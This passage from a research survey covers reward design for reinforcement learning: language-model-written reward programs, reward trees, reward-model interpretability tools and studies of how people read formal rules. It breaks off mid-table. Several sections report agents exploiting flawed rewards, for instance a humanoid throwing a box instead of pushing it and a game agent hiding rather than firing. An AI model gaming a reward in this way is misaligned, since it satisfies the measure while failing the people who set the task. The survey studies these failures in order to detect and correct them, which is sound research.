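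The search needs a measure of which agent is best, and Eureka uses the true reward or success rate. The environment reward therefore still determines the outcome, but by selecting programs instead of training the agent directly. If that measure ignores the rug, the search will not favour a program that penalises it.

### Testing a program before training

Training an agent on every candidate reward program takes a lot of compute. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) presents CARD, which first tests each revised program on recorded trajectories. If the program ranks them in the right order, CARD trains an agent and reports the results to the language model. If not, CARD skips training, tells the language model that its revision may have made the reward worse, and has it revise the program again.

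*PROF* (2025) scores programs entirely from recorded data. It takes expert demonstrations, generates noisy trajectories for comparison, and uses both to score candidate programs. The best and worst programs then form a preference pair that guides the next revision.

These tests can detect only the mistakes that a program makes on the recorded trajectories. A program that rewards the robot for holding on to the mug will pass if the robot either delivered the mug or never reached it in every trajectory. The agent may then discover in training that it can earn reward by holding the mug without delivering it.

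### Code from demonstrations alone

The methods above all start from a description of the task. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, asked whether a language model could recover the reward program from demonstrations alone, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Their method starts with states from expert and random behaviour and looks for code that gives the expert states higher rewards. The score of a program $r$ is

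$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D_r(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\big[\log(1 - D_r(s))\big], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

$D_r(s)$ is the estimated probability that state $s$ came from an expert. For example, if the policy chooses the action with probability 0.25, a reward of 2 gives $D_r = 7.39/7.64 \approx 0.97$ and a reward of −3 gives about 0.17.

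Source code has no gradient, so GRACE uses evolutionary search. It keeps a population of programs and favours those with high scores. The language model receives a program's code, some states that the program scored wrongly and the rewards it gave them, then writes a corrected version. If necessary, GRACE also trains an agent on the best program and adds the states this agent visits to the non-expert examples.

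Programs based on eight demonstrations per level perfectly separated expert from non-expert states on 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". An agent trained on one program shared across many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the environment reward. GAIL, a standard method that learns a neural-network reward, reached 31% with 2,000 demonstrations per task.

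Perfect separation did not guarantee a good reward. In a level where the agent has to open the door that matches a key, the GRACE agent succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for an agent with the environment reward. When the instruction was to open two doors in a particular order, GRACE often produced a program that ignored the order. Sapora and colleagues say one relevant counterexample is enough to fix such an error, but first someone has to notice the error or the agent has to encounter it by chance.

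### Requests that change the task

Text2Reward and Eureka refine a reward for a fixed goal, but people also change their minds. For *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues collected free-form requests from people who watched a simulated robot arm. In a typical sequence, a person asks "can it start further back?" and then says "no, get it to the center." To follow the second request, the system must identify what "it" refers to and still make the robot start further back.

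In ROSETTA, a language model first rewrites a person's request as a complete statement, using images of the last attempt and earlier requests. It then divides the task into stages, and another model writes several versions of the reward program. The person watches an agent trained on each version and chooses a favourite.

Across 116 requests in 35 sequences, people were more satisfied with the new behaviour than the old 86% of the time. The agents' average success rate was 87%. ROSETTA did better than Text2Reward and Eureka when a request changed the task, and about equally well when it only corrected the robot's performance. Each method had one revision per request in this comparison, although Text2Reward and Eureka were designed to improve a reward over several rounds.

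ROSETTA's success rates can be misleading because its language model also writes the test for success. When the model ignored an unusual request and returned almost the same program as before, the agent could score highly on the old goal. A person could also prefer a failed attempt. One person asked the robot to push a ball along the table to a spot next to a bin, instead of picking it up and placing it there. The agents with high success rates picked up the ball, and the person chose a video in which the robot pushed it gently and failed.

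Some requests, such as "Bring all the mugs before you start on the plates," depend on what the robot has already done, so the reward needs a memory, which a reward machine would supply with its stages. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, have the language model write two functions instead of one:

$$r_H(o^-, s, o) \quad \text{and} \quad r_L(s, o, a).$$

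The high-level reward $r_H$ scores the choice of a new subtask $o$ in state $s$, given the previous subtask $o^-$, which serves as the memory. The low-level reward $r_L$ scores an action $a$ during subtask $o$.

In a simulated rescue task, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before moving on to the next. When prompted for a single ordinary reward function, the language model often used a variable that did not exist, `last_delivered_type`. Of the ordinary programs whose agents completed the task, 12.5% led to the requested delivery order, compared with 77% for the two-level programs.

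The separation also helped in a cooking task that did not strictly require it. An ordinary function could have expressed the required chopping order, but only one candidate did so correctly. Thirty participants, 15 for each task, watched videos of the agents and rated how well they followed the requested order from 1 to 5. Agents trained with the two-level rewards scored 4.76 in the rescue task and 4.47 in the cooking task, while those trained with ordinary rewards scored 2.42 and 1.70.

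### Success without following the instruction

Lee and colleagues designed the Reward Design Agent (RDA) to address a weakness of Eureka. In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid has to walk to a box, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The agent trained on Eureka's program threw the box. The environment counts the task as a success as soon as the centre of the box is within 10 centimetres of the target, measured horizontally, so a throw can succeed as well as a push. Eureka's language model receives the success rate and the average, lowest and highest value of each reward component, and it can't tell from these numbers that the agent threw the box.

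RDA adds a model that can interpret images, GPT-5, and runs for five rounds:

1. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks. The box task has seven.
2. It writes four or eight reward programs, each a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each program.
4. GPT-5 looks at images and reward values from three attempts by each agent. It gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and writes down its reasons.
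5. The program with the highest average score goes forward. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, and then writes improved versions of the program.

In one round, the humanoid leaned on the box and pushed it with its torso. GPT-5 detected this in the images and reworded the subtask to require both palms on the box. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for instance, the humanoid would receive a tenth of that reward.

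Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tasks for a robot arm and four for a humanoid, with three training runs each. They measured success with the benchmarks' own tests. To measure alignment with the instruction, they had another model, GPT-4.1, rate five videos of each agent from 1 to 5, four times per video. They then converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1. They say they divided it by 5, but that could not give a score below 0.2, and they report 0.08 for one reward, so they probably subtracted 1 and divided by 4.

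| Reward | Arm: alignment | Arm: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Eureka used the same model (GPT-5) and training budget as RDA. The two methods perform similarly on the short arm tasks, where there are few ways to succeed without following the instruction. On the humanoid tasks, RDA's agents follow the instruction much better but succeed slightly less often. In the box task, RDA reached full success early in the search, when its alignment was 0.30. Later rounds raised its alignment to 0.68, while Eureka reached 0.28.

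The difference seems to come mainly from the visual analysis of the attempts. In tests on the box task and a task with a charger, adding this analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Adding the subtasks raised success to 1.0 but barely changed alignment.

However, no people rated the videos. RDA selects programs that GPT-5 judges favourably, and GPT-4.1, from the same company, then grades the result. Lee and colleagues used a different model for grading to reduce bias, but the two models' judgements may still differ from people's in the same ways. I trust the direction of the result more than its size, because throwing a box is clearly different from pushing it gently.

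RDA is also expensive, with 240 to 360 hours of GPU time for one humanoid task.

### Reading the programs

Lee and colleagues print one of GPT-5's first programs for the box task. It has clear names, such as `reward_hand_contact`, and comments that link the code to the subtasks. The program adds up 12 terms. Eleven have weights between 0.05 and 0.15, and success has a weight of 8, described in a comment as a "large terminal bonus". These weights raise the problems of scale and frequency that affect any weighted sum.

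The bonus for delivering the box is too small. If the humanoid pushes the box to within 15 centimetres of the target and then just stays on its feet, the terms for closeness, a steady box and stopping near the goal give it $0.14 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.23$ per step. With the training discount factor of 0.98, that adds up to about 11.6. Delivering the box ends the episode and earns at most 9.1, including all the other terms. In the attempt that Lee and colleagues show, the box comes to rest near the target without counting as delivered, although the logged terms have different names and may belong to another program.

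GPT-5 did identify a similar problem in the charger task. The arm held the plug just in front of the socket, and GPT-5 concluded that the reward hardly rose beyond that point. It found the cause by comparing the program with the agent's behaviour, which someone with only the code cannot do.

A reward program's constants can matter as much as its structure. One program for the charger task rewarded closeness to the socket with $e^{-200d}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres. At five centimetres this is only 0.00005, which gave the arm almost no guidance. GPT-5 changed 200 to 20, which raises the value to 0.37. Both versions reward closeness, so a reader who doesn't calculate the values will see little difference.

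Comments can be wrong as well. Sapora and colleagues print a GRACE program for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, whose inputs are numbered features without names. A comment promises a "strong bonus" for negative values of feature 0, but the code contains these two lines:

```python
reward += jnp.minimum(0.0, state[0]) * 2.0
reward -= jnp.maximum(0.0, state[0]) * 2.0
```

If the feature $x$ is −1, the first line adds −2, which is a penalty. If it is +1, the second line subtracts 2. Together the lines equal $-2|x|$, so the reward is highest when the feature is zero. GRACE's agents still scored an average of 2,143 on Hopper, close to the 2,212 of agents trained on the true reward, so no one would have discovered the false comment from the agents' performance.

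Other mistakes are hard to spot because the programs are long. GRACE's reward program for setting a timer on an Android phone is about 220 lines, most of which extract numbers from text. If it finds no digits in the instruction, it defaults to 60 seconds, so it would reward the agent for setting a one-minute timer when the instruction is "Set a timer for half an hour". The error is easy to understand once someone points to the line, but a reader has to think of an instruction without digits to find it.

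In practice, people read few of these programs. One RDA run on a humanoid task produces 40 of them, and GPT-5 selects the best by scoring the agents' behaviour. The people who gave feedback in Text2Reward saw a video and a learning curve but no code. ROSETTA's users also chose from videos, and they picked the agent with the highest success rate only 66% of the time, so automatic selection by success rate would often have chosen a different agent. Srivastava and colleagues did ask roboticists to compare the code with the requests, and the programs scored 78% for how well they matched.

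### What the program has to perceive

The line `rug.contains(robot.position)` is easy to read because it leaves out the difficult step of locating the rug. A simulator stores the rug's exact position, but a robot in a house has to find the rug with a camera. Text2Reward and ROSETTA trained their agents in simulation and used cameras only when running the finished policies on real arms. A robot that kept learning at home would also need the camera to compute its reward, and the program would not show whether the robot had mistaken the kitchen mat for a rug.

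Sapora and colleagues give "navigate to the cat" as an example of a goal that is hard to program, because no short piece of code can recognise a cat in an image. They suggest letting the program call a trained image recogniser. The code would stay short, but its most important line would depend on a neural network, which the reader can't inspect the way they can read code.

A language model can also judge the agent's progress directly instead of writing reward code. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. For direct judgement, a language model chose which of two observations showed more progress, and a neural network learned a reward from these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. This was the only method that produced useful rewards in all four settings, which were web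 tasks, the word game Wordle, the adventure game NetHack and a simulated robot arm.

The table shows success rates for the robot arm.

| Reward | Model | Extra help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, from images | GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| Code, from images | GPT-4o | Expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code, from state variables | Llama 3 70B | None | 0% |
| Code, from state variables | Llama 3 70B | Background knowledge | 10% |
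| Code, from state variables | GPT-4o | None | 5% |
| Code, from state variables | GPT-4o | Background knowledge | 76% |
| Direct judgement of images | PaliGemma | None | 72% |

Code did slightly better than direct judgement, but only when a strong model also had a demonstration or background knowledge about the environment. PaliGemma, a much smaller model, needed neither. These models date from 2024, and current ones write far better code, so they may no longer fail without that help. But even a better model needs variables that describe what the instructor cares about, and in a real house something has to measure them.

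## What makes a reward function interpretable

People use the word "interpretable" for four different properties of a reward, and a reward can have any one of them without the others. Two of these are that a person can read the reward and that a person can work out its value by hand. For example, a reward program that calls an image recogniser can be easy to read, but nobody can work out by hand what reward it will give for a particular picture.

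### Four properties

- A reward is readable if a person can follow its terms and say what behaviour they are meant to reward.
- It is computable if a person can work out its value for a given case.
- It is traceable if a person can follow a value back to its causes, such as a branch of the function or an instructor's judgement in the training data.
- An explanation of a reward is faithful if it matches what the function really does.

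The table gives four invented rewards for the mug robot, each with only one of these properties.

| Property | Reward | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | `-carelessness(video)`, with the comment "penalises spills" | A neural network computes carelessness, and it reacts to speed instead of spills |
| Computable | A list of 10,000 numbered situations and their values, headed "penalises the rug" | Anyone can look up situation 4,071, but the list gives no rule and no reasons, and the heading is wrong |
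| Traceable | The instructor's rating of the most similar recorded delivery | Each value comes from one rating, but a neural network picks the delivery, supposedly by route and really by lighting |
| Faithful explanation | A large neural network with the note "touching the rug lowers the reward" | Tests with edited videos confirm the note, but the network itself remains opaque |

GRACE's program for Hopper was readable, but it contained a comment that explained the code falsely. ExpRD limits the number of rewarded states, which is at best a rough measure of readability.

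Researchers have either restricted the form of the reward so that people can read, compute and trace it directly, or left it opaque and explained it afterwards. Such an explanation is useful only if it is faithful to the reward.

### Reward trees

A reward tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about a step, such as "Is the robot on the rug?", and each path through the questions ends in a leaf with a fixed reward. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees from comparisons of trajectories. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, improved the method, which now has four stages:

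1. Return estimation. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the comparisons into an estimated total $g_i$ for each trajectory $i$.
2. Leaf values. The method spreads each total evenly over the trajectory's $T_i$ steps. If $n_{il}$ of those steps fall in leaf $l$, the leaf's reward is the average
$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}.$$
3. Growth. The method tries every feature and threshold, and adds the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons.
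4. Pruning. It removes questions one by one and keeps the tree with the best balance between few errors and few leaves.

Suppose three ten-step deliveries have estimated totals of 0, −10 and −20, and spend 0, 2 and 6 steps on the rug. A tree with no questions gives every step −1, so the deliveries tie and the tree predicts none of the comparisons. If the tree asks whether a step is on the rug, steps on the rug get $(2\times(-1) + 6\times(-2))/8 = -1.75$ and all other steps get $-16/22 \approx -0.73$. The predicted totals are then −7.3, −9.3 and −13.4, in the right order.

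Steps off the rug get −0.73 instead of 0 only because some of them belong to bad deliveries. Spreading the totals evenly keeps the values traceable, but it also gives credit to anything that happens to accompany success. Bewley and Lecue ran into this problem when they collected comparisons from 62 people, about 600 for each of four simulated tasks. Agents trained on the resulting rewards learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pendulum, but failed in a maze and in a driving task.

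In the driving task, a car had to reach a goal. The reward tree penalised leaving a narrow band straight ahead of the start and, inside the band, rewarded facing away from the goal. In most of the recorded successes, the goal had been ahead of the car, so the car had driven forward. The mistake is obvious once someone reads the tree, though Bewley and Lecue describe using the tree to diagnose an agent that had already failed.

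Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three simulated aircraft tasks, using 1,000 comparisons per run. The table shows how much return the agent lost by using each learned reward instead of the true one, as a percentage of the gap in return between an agent with the true reward and a random agent. A negative number means the agent did better with the learned reward.

| Reward | Follow a jet | Chase a jet | Land |
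|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0 | −3.0 | 1.4 |
| Tree, improved growth rule | 12.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Tree, original growth rule | 28.4 | 12.6 | 6.2 |

A program used the true reward to make the comparisons. Performance barely dropped when up to about 20% of its answers were wrong, which is encouraging for use with people.

The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves. It gave a low reward for flying below an altitude of 50, which Bewley and colleagues traced to 30 time steps in four trajectories. They then found 49 comparisons between a trajectory that had dipped below 50 and one that had visited the neighbouring leaf, and the program had preferred the higher flight every time. They also traced a suspiciously high reward for being far from the other jet to one time step in one good trajectory. The tree had not learned the ideal distance of 20, since its lowest distance threshold was 43.3.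 The traces are impressive, but the people reading the tree had built it and knew the true reward.

Trees did worst on the task of following, where the true reward was a simple weighted sum. A tree can only approximate a steady slope with a series of constant steps, so a reward that is short as a weighted sum may be long as a tree. Bewley and colleagues suspect that trees catch up as the true reward becomes less linear, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

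*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) keeps the weighted sum, partly because it is interpretable. If the instructor prefers trajectory $A$ to $B$, the weights $w$ must satisfy $w\cdot(\phi(A)-\phi(B)) > 0$, where $\phi$ adds up the features of a trajectory. Each answer can rule out more weightings, leaving a set that fits all the instructor's answers.

### Trees that take images

A question about one measured feature is no use for a camera image, where a single pixel means little. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced each question with a small function of the whole input $x$. It gives a probability of going left,

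$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w\cdot x + b)}},$$

so gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. The number $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is.

The trained tree can compute its reward by averaging the values of all its leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each, or by using only the value of the most probable leaf. Suppose an image has a probability of 0.6 of reaching a leaf worth 1 and 0.4 of reaching a leaf worth 0. The averaged reward is 0.6 and the single-leaf reward is 1. If the agent improves and the first probability rises to 0.7, the averaged reward rises to 0.7, while the single-leaf reward stays at 1. The averaged reward is therefore denser, but a person can't trace it to a few decisions, as they can with the single-leaf reward.

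The table compares both versions with a neural network. In the first two tasks, the agent walks over a grid of handwritten digits and receives each digit's value as its reward. The other two tasks are Atari games.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, blended | Tree, single leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–3, % of best return | 99.5 | 98.1 | 95.3 |
| Digits 0–9, % of best return | 97.7 | 97.3 | 92.9 |
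| Breakout, score | 48.9 | 29.3 | 16.6 |
| Beam Rider, score | 254.9 | 94.9 | 64.1 |

The game scores are averages over the middle half of the runs, and the trees' game scores come from the better of two training variants. Making the reward traceable lowers the score by a few points on the digits and loses most of it in the games. Kalra and Brown found even the tree for the digits 0–9 hard to interpret, although it was only four questions deep.

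The smallest tree, which had three questions, was the most informative. It rewarded an agent for balancing a pole on a cart that must stay on a short track. In normal tests the agent lasted the full 200 steps with the single-leaf reward, but a plot of the three questions showed that they depended almost entirely on the pole's angle. The tree ignored the ends of the track because in the training data the pole had usually fallen long before the cart reached them. When the cart started near the end of the track, the agent averaged about eight good steps, compared with 172 for an agent trained on the true reward. A neural-network reward had the same fault, but only the agent's behaviour revealed it.

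In Beam Rider, Kalra and Brown sorted screens by the path each took through the tree. Screens with a yellow flash earned no reward. The flash appears both when the agent destroys an enemy and when it loses a life. Agents trained on this reward hid at the side of the screen and never fired. Kalra and Brown spotted the error in the reward before training, but they knew the game and what to look for.

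### Scores with names

Language reward models judge text, for which neither pixels nor coordinates are much help. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, make the model predict ten named attributes of an answer before it gives a reward. They include correctness, safety, verbosity and readability. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

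$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y),$$

where $c_k$ is the score on attribute $k$ and the weight $w_k$ depends on the prompt.

Suppose that for a question about medicine, correctness has a weight of 0.7, readability 0.3, and the other attributes zero. One answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for readability, for a reward of 0.75. Another scores 0.6 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.69. A reader can see that the first answer gained 0.21 over the second from correctness and lost 0.15 on readability, but not why it scored 0.9 for correctness, because a neural network produced both that score and the weights.

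Nobody knows how much this form reduces accuracy. Laguna and colleagues did not compare it with an opaque reward model, and they generated the preferences by combining the attribute scores, so the preferences already fitted the form. GPT-4o supplied the attribute labels. The main experiment tested how to choose which labels to collect when labels are expensive. Choosing the labels expected to most reduce the model's uncertainty improved the attribute scores faster than choosing at random, while the accuracy of predicted preferences stayed about the same.

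The names of the scores can also be misleading. Laguna and colleagues cite evidence that a named score in such a model can contain information that its name doesn't describe. If a "readability" score also reflects length, for example, the arithmetic is still correct but the explanation is unfaithful.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links words to a reward more loosely. People compare two clips of behaviour and record their reasons, and the model learns to predict the reasons alongside the reward. The reasons add information about what people meant, but a model can predict the right reason without basing its reward on it.

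### Finding what an opaque reward responds to

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that affect the output most. One can compute the reward's gradient with respect to each pixel, or blur one region at a time and record how much the reward changes. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied both methods to neural networks trained directly on the true rewards, which should be easier to learn from than human feedback.

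In a small grid, an agent earned 1 for moving onto a goal block in one of two corners. The reward network saw pictures from before and after each step. It would need the first picture to apply the true rule, because the agent covers the block in the second. But the saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it gave 1 when no goal block was visible, and tested this with handmade pictures. The reward was about 1 with the block removed, about 0 with two blocks and the agent on one of them, and strongly negative with many blocks.

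The explanation came from the map and was then tested with the edited pictures. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, recommend this approach after finding that researchers often draw subjective and untestable conclusions from saliency maps of game-playing agents.

A saliency map can correctly show what a learned reward responds to and still be a poor guide to whether a fault matters. In the game Seaquest, the learned reward responded mainly to the score display, and it became much noisier when Michaud and colleagues removed the display. Yet agents trained on the learned reward then scored 58% as much as agents trained on the true reward, up from 41%. In Breakout, the learned reward responded to the ball and did not change when the display was removed, but the agents' relative score fell from 39% to 35%. Saliency treats all changes in output alike, even though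 doubling every reward does not affect which behavior is best, while swapping the rewards for the two best outcomes may. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* warns that saliency maps can give engineers a false sense of security.

### Simplifying before plotting

Potential-based shaping can make a simple reward look complicated without changing the task. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use shaping to simplify rewards instead. They add the potential-based term that makes the reward as simple as possible, then plot the result. They measure simplicity either by how small the rewards are on average, as a proxy for sparsity, or by how little they change from one step to the next.

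In a grid of 100 cells, Jenner and Gleave started with a reward of 1 at the goal and disguised it with three kinds of shaping, including a random one. The search recovered something close to the original each time, but rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations still looked noisy afterward. They attribute the remaining noise to real errors in the learned rewards, which no potential could remove. They judged all the plots by eye and did not ask other readers to assess them.

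The reward with the smallest average size also may not have the fewest non-zero entries. In the corridor of four steps, the original reward is a single 1 among eight numbers, so its average size is 0.125. The shaped table has four non-zero entries, but their average size is about 0.07. Minimizing average size would therefore miss the original reward, which is the easiest to describe. Jenner and Gleave suggest using several measures of simplicity and letting the user choose among the results, which would help here. They also point out that an agent may learn differently from two equivalent rewards, so the plotted reward can describe the task accurately but not the training.

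### Pairs of trajectories

Plots become impractical when a reward depends on many things. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert, 2024) instead shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Each explanation compares two short trajectories from the same starting state and gives the average reward of each. If the mug robot averages 0.1 on the detour and −0.4 when it cuts the corner, a viewer can guess that the rug affects the reward.

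Their method searches for pairs of trajectories that score well on six criteria. The two trajectories should have different rewards but otherwise be similar. Both should be short and realistic, and they should start at a moment when the choice of action matters. Each new pair should also differ from earlier ones.

Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs of trajectories on a neural network in place of a human reader. They trained it on 800 pairs from a simulated burning building, described by 46 hand-chosen features, and then had it predict the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards, so they explained at most 36% of the variation. Pairs with a large difference in reward improved its predictions the most. Keeping the trajectories short hardly helped, but Wehner and colleagues warn that people may well need short ones because they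 can follow only a few differences at once. No person would study 800 pairs, so the result mainly shows that the pairs contain usable information.

### Scoring every possible word

Language reward models can be tested on every one-token answer to a question, where a token is a word or a fragment of text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token in each model's vocabulary, up to about 256,000 answers.

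Two models from the same developer gave different results. One scored variants of "love" and "wonder" highest and words for violence lowest. The other scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest-scored tokens were mostly fragments of code. Both also gave some of their lowest scores to terms for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these terms often appeared in rejected answers during training, and that the models therefore penalised the words themselves.

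They then compared the models with people's rankings of more than 7,000 things and concepts on a public website. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between models and people, and 0.55 between pairs of models. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked them about 6,600th on average. The website's users are not a representative sample, but sampling can't easily explain a gap of that size.

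Some tokens scored well as answers to both the "best thing ever" and "worst thing ever" questions, and many scored badly on both. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and in some models this held even after adjusting for how positive the words were.

The search covers every one-token answer to a given question, so it can't miss a surprising one. But people rarely want one-word answers from a language model, and there are far too many longer answers to test them all. Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to find some longer answers with extreme scores, but many were ungrammatical. Readers of a list of scores also have to guess the reasons for them.

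### Features and sentences

Some recent methods look for reasons inside the model. A language reward model typically ends with a weighted sum $r = w\cdot h$, where $h$ is a long list of internal numbers with no names. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite $h$ as a combination of a few features, turns this into

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction in $h$. If a feature has strength 2 and $w\cdot d_i = 0.3$, it adds 0.6 to the reward. *IR$^3$* (2026) uses this breakdown as a scorecard for finding features that raise the reward without improving the answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such analyses, notes that the features leave a small part of the variation in reward unexplained.

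A reward value can be traced to the features that are summed to produce it, but a person still has to name those features. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) names features after the tokens that activate them most. One feature responded to mathematical symbols such as "matrix" and "theta". Another seemed to represent procedural and evaluative words, such as "formula" and "must", but it also responded to common function words. The paper does not claim that either feature causes good reasoning.

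He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test explanations in *RewardExplainer* much as Michaud and colleagues tested theirs. A language model compares a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and describes a behaviour that might explain the difference, such as "gives numbered steps". The researchers then add this behaviour to the low-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and remove it from the high-scoring answer, which should lower its reward. They also train the language model to prefer explanations that pass both tests.

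For three reward models, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time. Much smaller models trained to pass the tests reached 38% to 48%, so more than half of their explanations still failed at least one. Some of those explanations may still be right, because it is hard to add numbered steps to an answer without also making it longer or clearer.

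## Do people understand the rewards they are shown

An explanation can pass RewardExplainer's editing tests and still mean nothing to the person reading it, so researchers also need to test explanations on readers, which they often don't do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called rules in formal logic interpretable. None had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors.

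### Approving rules that allow failure

A formal rule has one exact meaning, which makes it a good test of the idea that people understand whatever is explicit. Signal temporal logic, for example, states conditions on measured quantities over time. $G_{[a,b]}$ means "at every step from $a$ to $b$", and $F_{[a,b]}$ means "at some step from $a$ to $b$". For the mug robot, someone might write

$$G_{[0,10]}(\text{off the rug}) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,20]}(\text{mug delivered}).$$

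The rule requires the robot to stay off the rug until step 10 and deliver the mug by step 20. The fourteen-step detour obeys this rule, but so does waiting beside the rug until step 10 and then driving across it. A reader who thinks only of the detour will approve the rule, even though the instructor wanted to forbid driving across the rug.

Siu and colleagues gave 62 people problems of this kind, set in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding stationary red players. Participants saw a starting position and a rule, and judged whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. They could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. Each person judged 30 cases and earned extra money for correct answers.

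Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half the rules were valid. Participants leaned towards answering "valid", and were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

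Accuracy did not differ significantly whether the rules appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees, so the symbols were not the main obstacle, although participants preferred the English. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. A reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether a rule is safe, because the 13 participants who knew formal methods were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and the other 49 were only slightly better at telling the two apart.

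### Working through examples

If people approve rules too quickly, making them look for examples first might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 people, who judged whether a rule guaranteed that a robot would reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. One group only read the rules. Before answering, a second group had to draw routes that were supposed to obey the rule, either three winning routes to support "valid" or one losing route to support "invalid". A third group did the same, but a program rejected any route that broke the rule.

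The three groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, with no significant difference between them, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. With only two possible answers, guessing would give 50%, so these scores are not comparable with the 45% in the earlier experiment. Participants did about equally well on valid and invalid rules, so the bias towards approval did not reappear.

The drawings give some idea of why the exercise failed. In the group without automatic checks, 34% of the routes broke the rule they were meant to illustrate. When a rule was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right answers to come with a route that followed the rule. Some people evidently understood the rule well enough to follow it but missed the failure it allowed, while others gave the right answer but drew a route that the rule forbids.

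One participant's better method was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. The same method reveals the mistake in the mug rule. A reader can easily find a way for the robot to stay off the rug, so they have to look for a way onto it.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic, a related language for describing the order of events. They began after a robotics talk in which the speaker made a mistake introducing the logic and the audience, some of whom knew it, did not notice. First, 90 students on a logic course wrote and answered questions, which helped the researchers identify likely misconceptions. Three other groups then translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

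| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing them |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met the logic before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Suppose an instructor wants the robot to slow down whenever it is on the mat. Without "always", the formula for "if on the mat, then slow" applies only to the first moment of the episode, and the robot can speed across the mat after that.

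About half of the 57 students misunderstood "until" in at least one formula. In this logic, "off the rug until the mug is delivered" also requires the robot to deliver the mug eventually. Students who missed this requirement would think that a robot that stays in the kitchen forever obeys the rule.

An instructor can avoid the writing errors by letting a language model translate the instruction, as o3 did for reward machines. But someone still has to check the translation, and even the researchers misread about one short formula in seven.

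### Bars that divide up the expected reward

Experiments on rewards themselves have often used reward decomposition. The agent keeps a separate forecast for each type of reward and chooses the action with the highest total,

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a),$$

where $Q_c(s,a)$ is the discounted reward of type $c$ that it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A bar chart then shows the forecasts for each action.

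Suppose the mug robot stands at the edge of the rug with the mug. Crossing takes four steps, each with a penalty of 0.1, and going round takes eight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for the delivery, the bars would be:

| Route | Delivery | Rug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
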